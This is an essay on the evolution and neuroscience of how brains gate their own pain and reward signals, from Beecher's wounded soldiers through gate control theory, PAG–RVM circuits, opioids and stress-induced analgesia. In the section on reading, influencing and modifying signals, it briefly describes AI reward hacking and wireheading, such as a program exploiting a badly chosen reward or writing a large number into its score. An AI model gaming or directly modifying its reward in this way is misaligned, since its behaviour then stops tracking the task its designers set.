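# Why evolution let brains partially gate their own pain and reward signals

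## What it means for a brain to control its own pain and reward signals

A nervous system uses pain and reward as feedback to adjust what an animal does. A burnt paw hurts and the animal pulls it away, while ripe fruit tastes good and the animal returns to the same tree the next day. The strength of these signals depends on the brain as well as on events, because brains can raise or lower both signals before they drive behaviour or learning, which is called gating. For pain, brains have a dedicated pathway from the brainstem to the spinal cord that changes how strongly injury signals pass upward.

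It seems strange that a brain can partly control its own pain and reward signals, because a signal can correct an animal's behaviour only if the animal cannot silence it. Engineers follow the same rule when they build learning machines. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the learning agent by definition, because reward sets the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

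But an animal with no control over its pain would also be in trouble. In an evolutionary review of pain behaviour in *Pain*, Williams (2023) points out that unmodulated pain would disable an animal under attack, just when it most needs to run or fight. At the other extreme, people born unable to feel pain tend to fare very badly. So an animal seems to need some control over its pain and reward signals, but full control would probably ruin it. The puzzle is how evolution produced partial control and what keeps that control limited.

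### The basic terms

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened tissue damage, whether or not the animal feels it. A hand that touches a hot pan, for example, jerks back by reflex. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman point out in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021) that this reflex could in principle work in a creature that felt nothing.

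Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually, but not always, accompanies nociception. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its widely used definition in 2020, after nearly two years of argument. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes that process. The IASP now defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or one that resembles such an experience. The notes to the definition add that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and that an animal may feel pain even if it cannot report it.

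The distinction between nociception and pain matters for nearly every animal experiment in this field. Experimenters usually measure withdrawal, for instance by finding how stiff a hair must be to make a mouse lift its paw, and Williams notes the criticism that such a test may detect only a reflex. If a threat makes the mouse slower to lift its paw, the threat has weakened a response to nociception. It is often reasonable to infer that the mouse also hurts less, but the test does not measure that directly.

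A similar distinction separates rewards from reward signals. In everyday speech, a reward is a thing, such as a mouthful of juice. Barto (2012), following neuroscientists, uses "reward signal" in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* for what the brain's reward system produces when a thirsty animal drinks the juice. Relief can also be a reward. *Shared and distinct neural pathways of aversive and appetitive pain-related learning* treats the easing of pain as a rewarding experience that people learn to predict from cues.

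Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward and less punishment. For example, a program that loses a point for every step it takes in a maze learns to take the short way out after enough runs.

In most models, this learning is driven by prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. An unexpected shock produces a large error, but the error has almost disappeared by the twentieth time the same warning tone precedes a shock. Sengupta and McNally (2014), in *A role for midline and intralaminar thalamus in the associative blocking*, used a standard demonstration of this in rats. They first taught the rats that one cue predicted a shock, then presented that cue together with a new one and gave the shock again. These rats feared the new cue less than control rats without the earlier training did. On the usual account,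 they learned little about the new cue because the first cue already led them to expect the shock.

### Steering now and teaching for later

Feedback steers what an animal does now and teaches it what to do next time. Seymour, in a separate review also called *Pain*, uses the example of a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling the hand away limits one burn, but the larger benefit is that the child avoids hot stoves afterwards. Seymour thinks this teaching role is what shaped the pain system over evolution. Learning from pain is harder than reacting to it, because the mistake may have come several steps earlier. If a chain of five actions ends in pain, any of the five could be at fault. Reinforcement learning handles this by adjusting the prediction at each step using the prediction at the next, so that the warning gradually moves back to the earliest reliable sign of trouble.

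Gating can affect either job. Experiments with naloxone, a drug that blocks the receptors for opioids, the morphine-like substances the body uses to relieve its own pain, make it fairly clear that gating affects the teaching. *The Opioid Receptor Antagonist Naloxone Enhances First-Order Fear Conditioning, Second-Order Fear Conditioning* reports that rats given naloxone learn more fear, which implies that their own opioids normally limit this learning. The shock may hurt more without opioids, but that probably doesn't explain all of the added fear, since the drug also strengthened second-order conditioning, in which a rat learns to fear a cue that was paired with another feared cue instead of a shock.

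The same paper gives the equation that most of this research starts from, the Rescorla–Wagner model:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome such as a shock, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present, λ is the level of prediction that the shock can support, and α and β are the effectiveness of the cue and the shock. The term in brackets is the prediction error. If α × β is 0.5 and λ is 1, the association rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three shocks, and continues toward 1 with further shocks.

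If the brain damps the shock by halving β, the figures become 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58, and they still approach 1. If it lowers λ to 0.6 instead, they become 0.3, 0.45 and 0.53, and they level off at 0.6 however many shocks follow. A lower β delays the animal's learning that a place is dangerous, while a lower λ keeps it from ever learning how dangerous the place is. Two kinds of gating that look the same from outside on a single trial could therefore do quite different amounts of harm.

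Ideally, the brain would block pain's immediate effect on behaviour without weakening its effect on learning, so that a wounded animal could escape and still remember the injury. Seymour explains why this is hard to build. Reflexes and other innate defences have to be fast, so they branch off close to where nociceptive signals enter the spinal cord. To stop these defences from interfering with escape, the brain has to weaken the signal at or near that point, and everything further up then receives the weaker signal. The circuits for controlling behaviour and for learning also overlap higher up. The periaqueductal gray (PAG), a midbrain region that organises defensive behaviour and the pain relief that accompanies it, also responds to aversive prediction errors in human brain scans, according to *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*.

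When the brain suppresses pain signals, it probably loses only some of the information they carry. Seymour cites evidence that the brain's control over the spinal cord acts more on C-fibres than on A-delta fibres, which seem to carry the finer detail about a stimulus. The brain can also receive the information in a pain signal without the unpleasantness. Surgeons have treated unbearable chronic pain by removing the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Kolodny and colleagues quote a description of patients who still felt the pain afterwards but did not mind it.

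Some gating may even help an animal learn from pain. Seymour argues that a brief pain should hurt more when the animal is uncertain about its cause, can do something about it, and has time ahead to use what it learns. In other conditions, the animal has less to learn from the same injury. If that is right, animals would learn more from pain of adjustable strength than from pain of fixed strength, which would partly explain why brains evolved to gate it. It is still puzzling that an animal reduces pain in order to escape or eat, since it then risks learning less from the injury.

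### Reading, influencing and modifying a signal

Here, an agent is any animal or program that learns and acts. How much it can harm its own feedback depends on whether it can read the signal, influence it indirectly, or modify it directly.

Reading a signal means using it, or knowledge of how it arises, as information. In a classic conditioning procedure that Seymour describes, animals learn that a painful stimulus comes before food. After training, the stimulus makes them anticipate food and triggers no defensive response. They must still detect the stimulus to use it as a cue, so animals can read a signal even after it has lost most of its unpleasantness. Sutton and Barto set no limit on how much an artificial agent can know about how its reward arises. An agent may know exactly how its environment produces reward and still face a hard task, much as a person may know how a Rubik's cube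 works and fail to solve it.

A brain influences its pain or reward signal when it changes the signal through the events or cues that normally govern it. *Contextual control of conditioned pain tolerance and endogenous analgesic systems* describes an experiment in which mice were given acetic acid, an irritant, over three days of training. On the fourth day, these mice were less sensitive to pain in the training context than mice without that history, and naloxone abolished the difference. The experimenters put the mice in that context, but a mouse that returned on its own would presumably lower its own pain, and could do so only by going where the cue was. The AI counterpart is an old worry that a program will exploit a badly chosen reward while its reward mechanism works as designed. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even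 if that meant losing the game.

Modifying a pain or reward signal means changing it, or the machinery behind it, directly rather than through the events it should track. Rats do this when they press a lever to send current into their own brains, though only because an experimenter has implanted an electrode. The Next Web (2021) traces the word "wireheading" to those experiments. In AI, it means that an agent drives its own reward signal directly. A program that can write to the memory address holding its score could do this by entering a large number.

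A brain can also have access to different targets: the signal itself, the evaluator that issues it, or the memory of it. Pain relief in the spinal cord acts on the signal. Hunger acts on the evaluator. Barto recounts a 1971 experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When tested later without being deprived of food, they immediately ran more slowly, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. Memory is the least visible target. People find a pain that tapers off less aversive than one that builds up, and Seymour takes this as a sign that they may store a model of the whole episode. Changing that record would alter later choices without changing the original pain. For an AI agent, the evaluator is the person, program or model that judges its work, and the memory may be a file of notes on earlier attempts.

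Whether a brain's own pain relief counts as direct modification of the signal or only influence over it depends on what counts as the agent. Barto insists that the learner in reinforcement learning is a component of an animal, not the whole animal. The evaluator, which Barto calls the critic, is inside the nervous system but outside the part that learns. The brain as a whole modifies its pain signal directly, since it sends nerve fibres to the place where the signal comes in, but the part that weighs options and learns from outcomes may only be able to influence the signal. Someone with toothache cannot stop the pain just by deciding to, though a fire in the building might stop it for a while.

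A brain has controlled access to its pain and reward signals when it can adjust them only under conditions that the agent cannot set at will. The comparison with self-marked exams is then less apt than it first looked, because one part of the nervous system adjusts the signals that another part learns from. The risk depends on which conditions the adjusting part responds to and whether the learning part can fake them.

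### What "evolution let" stands for

Saying that evolution "let" brains partially gate their own pain and reward signals is shorthand for selection among heritable designs. Ancestral animals differed in how their nervous systems handled pain and reward, some of these differences passed to offspring, and designs that led animals to leave more descendants became common. *The value of consciousness* similarly proposes that some things feel good and others bad because, on average and over generations, there was an advantage in seeking the former and avoiding the latter.

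In a simulation Barto describes, Singh and colleagues gave artificial agents different reward functions, let each agent learn from its own, and scored the agents' behaviour with a separate fitness function across many environments. An automated search looked for the reward function that led to the highest fitness. Functions that also rewarded less obviously useful behaviour, such as exploration, could lead to higher fitness than those that rewarded only the bare requirements of survival and reproduction. Because the search selected for fitness rather than reward, it would not favour a gate that only made an agent more comfortable.

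Biologists distinguish the proximate question of how a gate works from the ultimate question of why selection favoured it. Williams complains that pain research has made good progress on the proximate question but paid little attention to the ultimate one. The naloxone results, for example, show that a form of pain relief depends on opioids, but not whether it ever saved an animal's life.

Williams recounts a squid experiment that gives very direct evidence of function. Researchers removed part of one arm from some squid, with or without anaesthetic, and then exposed injured and uninjured squid to predatory fish. The fish preferentially targeted the injured ones. Squid injured without anaesthetic became more responsive after the wound, started their defences earlier than squid that had been anaesthetised, and survived better. This suggests that increasing sensitivity after injury is useful,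 but it does not settle whether turning pain down is useful too. A capacity can also persist without having a benefit of its own. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* discusses the view that consciousness persisted by chance or as a by-product of something else, and the same could be true of some instances of pain relief.

"When can a brain gate its own signals?" can mean two things. The first is in which circumstances an individual animal's pain or reward goes up or down. For pain, Williams says that descending modulation, the brain's control over the signals coming up the spinal cord, switches on when the animal has to move to escape, hunt or forage. An experimenter can test that by putting animals in those situations. The second is under which selective conditions such a capacity spreads through a population. Answering that requires comparing designs over many generations,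 weighing the escapes and meals gained against the neglected wounds and missed lessons. How easily an animal could trigger the relief for comfort alone would matter a lot. The essayist Brian Tomasik expects evolution to have worked against organisms that fake their own inputs, though he calls the wider argument speculative.

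## From gate control theory to the brainstem pathway and the brain's own opioids, 1946 to 1983

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes compared pain to a bell on a cord. Fire pulls the cord at the foot, and the bell rings in the brain. Bourke (2013) writes in *What Is Pain?* that this mechanical picture dominated scientific and popular beliefs about pain into the mid-twentieth century. On this view, pain is a readout of injury, so a worse wound should hurt more, and the brain can't adjust its own pain.

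Surgeons had long known of exceptions. John Erichsen's textbook of 1853 noted that injuries in combat often pass unnoticed. In the First World War, the French surgeon René Leriche removed three fingers from one wounded Russian and a foot from another without anaesthetic, and saw neither man flinch. *Pain Sensitivity* (Bourke, 2014) includes both examples in a history largely about prejudice. Doctors of the time also claimed that slaves, labourers and "savages" hardly felt pain, so anecdotes about people who felt nothing were weak evidence.

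### Beecher's wounded soldiers

In *Pain in men wounded in battle* (1946), Henry Beecher, an American army doctor in Italy, replaced the anecdotes with counts. He questioned severely wounded men, consecutively as they came in as far as possible, and included only those who were clear-headed and not in shock. They had extensive soft-tissue damage, a compound fracture of a long bone, or a penetrating wound of the head, chest or abdomen. Bourke reports that, of 215 men, about a third felt no pain and another quarter felt only slight pain. Three-quarters did not want pain relief, even though the question reminded them that they could have it.

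Beecher did not think these men had simply become less sensitive, because a badly wounded man who reported no pain from his wound would still protest at a clumsy needle in a vein. The same observation makes stoicism a less likely explanation. Beecher suggested that the meaning of the injury made the difference, since a wound took a soldier out of danger and into a hospital, while an accident was the beginning of a disaster for a civilian.

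Beecher's figures show that a severe injury can come with little pain, but not that relief at leaving the battlefield was the cause. He counted only soldiers and could not compare men who welcomed their wounds with men who did not. Pain also depended on the type of injury. Nearly half of the men with abdominal wounds called their pain bad, probably because blood and the contents of the gut had spilled into the abdominal cavity, compared with 12% of those with chest wounds and 7% of those with head wounds.

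Ronald Melzack, a psychologist, and Patrick Wall, a physiologist, made Beecher's soldiers famous among pain researchers. In *Pain Mechanisms* (1965), they wrote that the men felt so little pain "presumably because they were overjoyed" to have escaped alive, and argued as if most of them had denied all pain, though only about a third had. In 1982 they and a colleague published a study of civilians that counts against this explanation. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005), 51 of 138 alert and coherent patients (37%) at an emergency clinic had felt no pain at the moment of injury. Most of the 51 began to hurt within an hour, though a few took nine hours or more. They were mainly embarrassed at seeming careless or worried about lost wages, and none was pleased about the injury or expected to gain from it.

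### The gate in the spinal cord

Besides the soldiers, Melzack and Wall cited patients with phantom limb pain or causalgia, a burning pain that can follow nerve damage, as evidence against the bell-and-cord model. Surgeons had cut the supposed pain pathway in such patients at almost every level from the nerve to the brain, but the pain usually came back. In some patients a gentle touch set off terrible pain, sometimes after a delay of 35 seconds, far too long to be explained by slow conduction in even the slowest nerve fibres.

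They proposed that the spinal cord contains a gate in the dorsal horn, where nerve fibres from the skin make their first connections. Thick, fast-conducting fibres and thin, slow-conducting fibres both excite neurons called transmission cells, or T cells. Both also connect to a layer of small cells called the substantia gelatinosa. These small cells weaken signals at the fibre endings, before the signals reach the T cells. Activity in thick fibres closes the gate by making the small cells more active, while activity in thin fibres opens it by making them less active. Once the output of the T cells passes a critical level, it triggers the whole response to injury, from startle and withdrawal to the experience of pain.

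Suppose someone presses on your arm. A light, sudden press mostly increases activity in thick fibres, so the T cells fire briefly and then the gate partly closes. A harder press recruits more fibres of both kinds, and their opposite effects on the gate roughly cancel, so T cell output rises slowly. If the pressure continues, the thick fibres adapt and stop firing while the thin ones keep going, so the gate opens and output rises steeply. Rubbing the skin then reactivates the thick fibres and lowers the output again, which would explain why people rub a bumped elbow. Thick fibres both excite the T cells and close the gate, which Melzack and Wall used to explain why vibration dulls weak pain but worsens strong pain.

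Some thick fibres send branches straight up towards the brain, and their signals arrive while the slow fibres are still delivering theirs. The brain can therefore identify a stimulus, compare it with past experience and send signals down to the gate before most of the slow input has passed through. Melzack and Wall needed this fast route to explain the behaviour of Pavlov's dogs, which had learned that a shock, burn or cut meant food. The dogs salivated and showed no sign of pain when they were injured at the usual spot, but howled when they were injured elsewhere on the body. A brain that reduced all pain equally could not produce this result. The scheme also implies that pain that builds slowly is easier to control than pain that builds fast, and Melzack and Wall gave heart pain as an example of pain that rises too quickly for the patient to control.

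In an interview published by IASP (2023), Wall recalled that he and Melzack had put the same theory in a 1962 paper, and that everyone ignored it. The 1965 version changed the field. Its lasting contribution was the claim that the nervous system adjusts nociceptive signals at their first connection in the spinal cord, and that the brain can take part by sending signals down to the cord. Almeida and Tavares (2026), in *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States*, still credit the theory with the basic concept behind their subject.

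The details of the gate control theory have held up less well. In *Pain Mechanisms*, Melzack and Wall doubted that the body has fibres dedicated to injury, partly because one search had found that only 7 of 421 faster fibres responded exclusively to intense stimulation. Physiologists have since established that such fibres, called nociceptors, are common in both the fast and the slow classes. Later experiments also did not support the exact wiring by which thin fibres were supposed to open the gate. Wall conceded some of this in a later restatement, *The gate control theory of pain mechanisms*, writing that the theory's diagram suffered from "excessive clarity" in its emphasis on the substantia gelatinosa and on control at the fibre endings. The theory also left a large gap. Melzack and Wall knew that stimulating the brain could change transmission in the spinal cord, but they did not identify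 a region that does this for pain.

### Relief from an electrode

David Reynolds found such a region in 1969. He performed abdominal surgery on rats without anaesthetic drugs while electrodes stimulated the periaqueductal gray (PAG) in their midbrains. Other researchers soon produced this effect, called stimulation-produced analgesia, in cats and monkeys.

In 1971 David Mayer and colleagues reported that stimulated rats ignored noxious stimuli but still responded to touch and other harmless cues, so the effect looked specific to pain rather than a result of stunning or distraction. Recordings from the spinal cord seemed to contradict this, because current in the PAG often suppressed neurons' responses to harmless touch too. *Descending control of nociception* (Heinricher, Tavares and colleagues, 2009) explains how later work resolved the conflict. An electric current excites every nerve fibre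 that runs past the electrode. Chemicals that excite only the local cell bodies, applied at the same sites, suppressed responses to noxious stimuli but not to touch.

A second problem was that stimulating the PAG often makes animals agitated, and it is hard to measure how quickly a rat flicks its tail from a heat source while the rat is trying to run away. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* describes a large survey in which researchers injected the excitatory chemical glutamate at 331 sites from the lower brainstem upwards and timed rats' responses to heat. The PAG was among the most effective regions for relieving pain, but many injections there also made the rats run and cry out. Injections further down, in the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), relieved pain without agitation. Some sites in the lower part of the PAG also produced what the researchers called pure analgesia.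 These results show that the pain relief is real and can occur without agitation.

### The brain's own opioids

Tiny amounts of morphine relieve pain when injected into the PAG. In 1973 three groups, led by Solomon Snyder, Eric Simon and Lars Terenius, independently found receptors in brain tissue that bind opioid drugs. It seemed unlikely that animals had evolved these receptors to respond to a drug from poppies, so researchers began looking for a substance made by the body that binds to them.

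In 1975, John Hughes, Hans Kosterlitz and colleagues identified two of the brain's own opioids. They extracted both from pig brains and named them enkephalins. Each is a peptide of five amino acids, and the two differ only in the last one. The enkephalins had the same effect as morphine on standard laboratory preparations of muscle, and naloxone eliminated that effect. Other researchers soon discovered two more kinds, endorphins and dynorphins.

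If electrodes in the midbrain relieve pain by releasing the brain's own opioids, naloxone should weaken the relief. Experiments in 1976 and 1977 found that it did, both in rats and in patients with implanted electrodes. Bagley and Ingram (2020), in *Endogenous opioid peptides in the descending pain modulatory circuit*, take these results as evidence that stimulating the lower part of the PAG releases the body's own opioids. Naloxone alone cannot show which opioid is responsible, or even that anything was released, because it only blocks a receptor. Later, more direct measurements showed that stimulating the PAG in rats mostly raises the level of one of the enkephalins there, while stimulating part of the hypothalamus, a region that regulates bodily needs, raises β-endorphin. In 2017, brain scans of patients receiving deep brain stimulation also indicated that the current released opioids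 in the PAG.

In some human studies naloxone blocked the pain relief from PAG stimulation, but in others it did not fully block it. The brain evidently has at least one chemical means of reducing pain besides opioids.

### How opioids switch the pathway on

Opioids inhibit neurons, yet morphine in the PAG activates a pathway through disinhibition: it inhibits neurons that were inhibiting others. Neurons that release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, constantly inhibit many of the PAG's output neurons. Suppose an output neuron would fire 20 times a second without GABA but fires only twice a second with it. If an opioid stops the release of GABA, the output neuron returns to firing 20 times a second, even though the opioid hasn't excited it directly.

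Bagley and Ingram report that opioids reduce GABA release onto neurons throughout the PAG, which fits this account. But the account is simplified, because opioids also reduce the release of glutamate, which excites the same neurons. Some output neurons also have opioid receptors, so opioids inhibit them directly. Pain relief depends on the net effect of these actions.

Endocannabinoids, substances the body makes that act on the same receptors as cannabis, can also free the PAG's output neurons from inhibition. In the lateral PAG, glutamate causes neurons to release an endocannabinoid, which reduces GABA release as opioids do, according to *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*. At least two chemical ways of lifting this inhibition therefore evolved, and naloxone blocks only the opioid one.

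### From the forebrain to the spinal cord

The freed PAG neurons connect mainly to the RVM and do not reach the spinal cord themselves. Neurons in the RVM send fibres to the dorsal horn. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s showed that pain relief produced by either the lateral or the lower part of the PAG depends on this relay.

The regions that assess a situation lie above the PAG and connect to it. They include the amygdala, which is central to fear, the hypothalamus, and parts of the frontal cortex. In a badly frightened rat, signals from the amygdala reach the PAG, the PAG drives the RVM, and the RVM weakens the message from a wounded paw at its first connection in the spinal cord. Chen and Heinricher (2022) note in *Shifting the Balance* that the RVM therefore affects reflexes, how strong a pain seems, and how unpleasant it is.

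The forebrain can influence this pathway, but the brainstem regions can also adjust nociception on their own, and animals can carry out complete defensive behaviours without any input from above the brainstem. The parts of the brain that plan and deliberate are connected to the machinery for pain relief, but that machinery is old, sits far below them, and responds to signals from several places at once.

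### ON-cells and OFF-cells

In 1983 Howard Fields and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in the RVM of lightly anaesthetised rats while applying painful heat. One group, which Fields called OFF-cells, stopped firing just before the animal pulled away. Another group, which he called ON-cells, fired in a burst at about the same moment. The rest, named NEUTRAL-cells, did neither, and nobody yet knows whether they affect pain.

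OFF-cells turned out to weaken nociceptive transmission. The animal responds less while they fire, and their pause allows it to withdraw. GABA causes this pause. Opioids prevent it, so the OFF-cells fire continuously and the animal may not respond to noxious stimuli at all.

Researchers took longer to understand ON-cells. Because these cells fire when OFF-cells fall silent, researchers first supposed that their only function was to silence the OFF-cells. Chen and Heinricher give two reasons for rejecting this. OFF-cells still pause when experimenters inactivate the ON-cells, and the ON-cells' burst almost always begins after the pause has started. The first reason is stronger than the second, which depends on timing. In newer recordings from 70 ON-cells and 60 OFF-cells, ON-cell firing began to rise about 1.7 seconds before the withdrawal, and OFF-cell firing began to fall about 1.5 seconds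 before it. These figures pool cells from different animals, so they don't establish the order within any one brain, but they do weaken the timing argument.

Recordings alone could not show what ON-cells do, because a cell that fires when an animal pulls away might be causing the movement, responding to it, or neither. So Heinricher's group injected drugs that change the firing of one class of cell and not the other, while measuring the animal's withdrawal threshold. Activating only ON-cells made animals more sensitive to pain, and blocking them reversed several kinds of heightened sensitivity.

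Both classes also change their activity without a stimulus, alternating so that one is active while the other is quiet. A rat withdraws from heat sooner if the heat arrives while the ON-cells are active. In the newer recordings, a typical cycle lasted roughly five minutes. After a withdrawal from a single painful stimulus, ON-cells were halfway back to their usual firing rate in about 15 seconds, but took more than three and a half minutes to get 90% of the way. All of these findings come from lightly anaesthetised animals, so the cycle may be different in an awake rat.

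### Why the same system amplifies pain

The PAG and RVM can increase pain as well as relieve it, because some RVM neurons, called ON-cells, promote pain signals. For years researchers called the pathway an analgesia system, a name that describes only its role in relieving pain.

Turning pain up can be useful. An animal that has just been hurt is probably still close to whatever hurt it. The burst of ON-cell activity lowers the animal's threshold for reacting to another noxious stimulus for seconds or minutes, so it pulls away faster the second time. Illness is another case. Prostaglandin E2, which produces fever by acting on part of the hypothalamus, also activates ON-cells when experimenters inject it there, making the animal more sensitive to pain. Heinricher and colleagues suggest that extra pain encourages a sick animal to rest, and that it keeps an animal watchful when danger is possible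 but not yet close.

Stress can reduce or increase pain. Intense fear reduces it by engaging OFF-cells through the amygdala. Mild stress, such as a puff of air to a rat's face, can increase it, and artificial stimulation of another part of the hypothalamus produces a similar increase through the ON-cells. The activity of both cell types also changes during eating, and a lasting shift towards ON-cell activity is one suspected contributor to chronic pain. When experimenters make both types fire together, pain decreases, though this seldom happens naturally.

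An evolutionary explanation therefore has to cover why brains intensify pain as well as why they suppress it, since the same small region of the brainstem does both. This also makes the arrangement look less like a loophole, because an animal cannot count on the pathway for comfort. Depending on circumstances, the pathway may increase its pain instead.

### Two kinds of relief in the PAG

The PAG organises defence as well as pain relief, in columns that run along its length. Researchers told the two most relevant columns apart by injecting excitatory chemicals into freely moving rats.

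| | Lateral column | Ventrolateral column |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Fight or flight | Stillness, little reaction to surroundings |
| Heart rate and blood pressure | Rise | Fall |
| Pain relief | Does not depend on opioids | Depends on opioids |
| Kind of pain that activates it | Brief, escapable | Prolonged, inescapable |

The changes in blood flow match the behaviour quite closely. Stimulating the front of the lateral column makes a rat face a threat and back away from it, and sends more blood to the head and face. Stimulating further back in the same column makes the rat run, and the extra blood goes to the hind legs. Stimulating the ventrolateral column, which lies lower, makes the rat go quiet. The evidence for the chemical difference is fairly strong. Opioids relieve pain when injected into the ventrolateral column but not the lateral column, and drugs that block opioid receptors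 weaken the relief from ventral sites but not from dorsal sites.

Researchers at first thought the columns sorted pain by where it came from. Painful heat on the skin activated the lateral column, and pain from muscles, joints or internal organs activated the ventrolateral one. This fitted the physician Thomas Lewis's observation, more than 80 years ago, that skin pain quickens the pulse and invigorates people while deep pain makes them withdraw. But prolonged skin pain turned out to activate the ventrolateral column as well. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* now describes the division as one between pain an animal can escape, such as that from a hot surface, and pain it cannot, such as that from an inflamed joint.

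People seem to have a similar layout. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* describes a study that used a high-powered scanner on 25 volunteers, who received brief heat on the skin or an injection of salt solution into a forearm muscle. The heat mainly activated the lateral column, and the muscle pain mainly activated the ventrolateral one. The bodily responses have been less consistent. In one study, salt injections under the skin and into muscle raised blood pressure and heart rate by similar amounts. In another, during 45 minutes of muscle pain, the activity of the nerves that constrict blood vessels steadily rose in some people and fell in others.

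The columns suggest one way evolution limited access to pain relief, since under natural conditions relief seems to come with a defensive behaviour. A rat that got relief from its lateral column would also use a lot of energy running or fighting, with its heart racing. Sites of pure analgesia complicate this argument, because an electrode there can relieve pain without the defensive behaviour. But the experimenter may be reaching parts of the circuit that the animal's own triggers do not activate separately.

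### What gets through about the wound

Pain relief does an animal less harm if some information about the injury still gets through, and the brain's control over the spinal cord seems to suppress signals from C-fibres more than those from A-fibres, which carry the finer detail. A-fibres have an insulating sheath and conduct faster than C-fibres, which have none. Bridget Lumb and colleagues tested how the PAG's effects on the two differ, and Heinricher and colleagues, including Lumb, review the results.

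An electric shock to a nerve excites both kinds of fibre at once in an unnatural volley, so the experimenters heated the skin at different speeds to activate mainly one kind. Heating it by about 7.5°C per second mainly activates A-fibres, and by about 2.5°C per second mainly C-fibres. When the experimenters activated the PAG, rats' withdrawals from slow heating weakened, but their withdrawals from fast heating did not change.

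They then recorded from neurons deep in the dorsal horn. Activating the PAG raised the temperature at which these neurons began to respond, by a similar amount for fast and slow heating. Above that temperature, a hotter stimulus still produced proportionately more firing during fast heating, so the neurons continued to signal how hot the skin was. During slow heating, PAG activation disrupted what relationship there had been between temperature and firing. In a related experiment with pinches, neurons with C-fibre input generally responded less after PAG activation, and neurons without C-fibre input responded more.

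A model from Lumb's group could produce this pattern. C-fibres end mostly near the surface of the dorsal horn, and their signals must pass through a chain of small neurons to reach the deeper layers. Descending fibres from the brainstem also end mostly near the surface, where they can interrupt the chain. Some A-fibres bypass the chain and connect directly to the deep neurons. Deep neurons with C-fibre input and those without it also inhibit each other, so suppressing the first group releases the second from inhibition.

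The selectivity is not perfect. Near the surface of the dorsal horn, the PAG suppresses responses to both kinds of fibre, and the deep neurons start responding at a higher temperature, so some weak A-fibre signals are lost too. But a fleeing animal should mostly keep the quick, precise signal of where it is hurt and how badly, while losing much of the slower one, which Heinricher and colleagues regard as potentially distracting. C-fibre input also helps make the spinal cord oversensitive after an injury, so suppressing it may reduce that oversensitivity.

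This partly solves the problem of how an animal can escape now and still learn from the wound later. These experiments measured reflexes and the firing of spinal neurons, so they don't rule out that a rat could receive accurate A-fibre signals during its escape and still remember the place as less dangerous than it was. Someone would have to test what rats remember after an injury during which the PAG was active.

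### From a pathway to a network

Recent reviews keep the route from the PAG through the RVM to the dorsal horn, but no longer treat it as a single chain of command. *The descending modulation of pain* (2025) describes several circuits with different functions that influence one another. Almeida and Tavares still find the phrase "top-down" useful, but warn that it can mislead readers into thinking that higher centres control passive relays below. The dorsal horn sends signals back up to the RVM, directly and through other brainstem regions, so an injury helps to control how strongly its own signal is transmitted. They also reject the idea that the PAG is a single centre for pain relief, because neighbouring neurons in it can have opposite effects. They say plainly that their overall scheme, a synthesis of other people's findings, is not a validated map.

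Geneticists can now switch on neurons that share a particular molecule, but nobody has found a molecule that marks only OFF-cells, and most cells of all three classes in the RVM release GABA. Activating GABA neurons there may therefore activate both cells that relieve pain and cells that worsen it. Human brain scans cannot separate ON-cells from OFF-cells either, because the two lie mixed together. Scans show activity in the RVM during placebo relief, for example, but not which type of cell is active.

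The classic experiments also relied heavily on adult male rats, and the circuit works somewhat differently in females and newborns. Bagley and Ingram report that female rats have more neurons running from the PAG to the RVM, though morphine activates a smaller share of them. Destroying the PAG neurons that carry the main opioid receptor disrupted morphine's pain relief in males but not in females. In newborn rats, opioids in the PAG increase activity in the spinal cord, and the effect reverses by adulthood. Any account of what this circuit evolved to do must be consistent with these differences.

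Most of what researchers had learned by 1983 came from experiments with electrodes and injected drugs, which a wild animal never encounters. In 2020, one of the basic unanswered questions Bagley and Ingram listed was still which stimuli cause the brain to release its own opioids in this circuit.

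## Stress-induced analgesia and the first explanation of its function, 1976 to 1990

In 1976 two research groups found that stress can trigger the brain's pain relief, an effect now called stress-induced analgesia. Huda Akil's group gave rats electric shocks to the feet, on and off, for 30 to 60 minutes. Afterwards the rats responded less to painful stimuli, and an opioid-blocking drug prevented this change. Ronald Hayes's group also saw rats become less responsive after several kinds of stress, including brief shock, but opioid blockers made no difference. The groups therefore disagreed about whether the brain's own opioids caused the effect.

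### Two kinds of relief from one kind of shock

James Lewis, Timothy Cannon and John Liebeskind resolved the disagreement in 1980 by testing continuous and intermittent shock in one laboratory. Lewis (1986), in *Multiple Neurochemical and Hormonal Mechanisms of Stress-Induced Analgesia*, reports that the two relieved pain equally well. Low doses of naloxone weakened the relief from intermittent shock, but even high doses did not affect the relief from three minutes of continuous shock at 2.5 milliamps.

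The group also tested for tolerance, in which an effect fades with repetition, as morphine's typically does. The pain relief produced by intermittent shock faded over 14 daily sessions and was almost absent in rats already tolerant to morphine. The relief produced by continuous shock showed neither pattern, so Akil and Hayes had both been right about their own experiments.

*Intrinsic mechanisms of pain inhibition*, by Terman, Shavit and colleagues, later showed that continuous shock alone can produce either opioid or non-opioid pain relief. In three-minute sessions, shocks of 1 to 2 milliamps produced opioid relief, and shocks of 2.5 to 3.5 milliamps produced non-opioid relief. At 2.5 milliamps, one or two minutes of shock produced opioid relief, and four or five minutes produced non-opioid relief. Forced swimming gave a similar result. Naloxone readily reversed the relief after a warm swim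 but had much less effect after a cold one.

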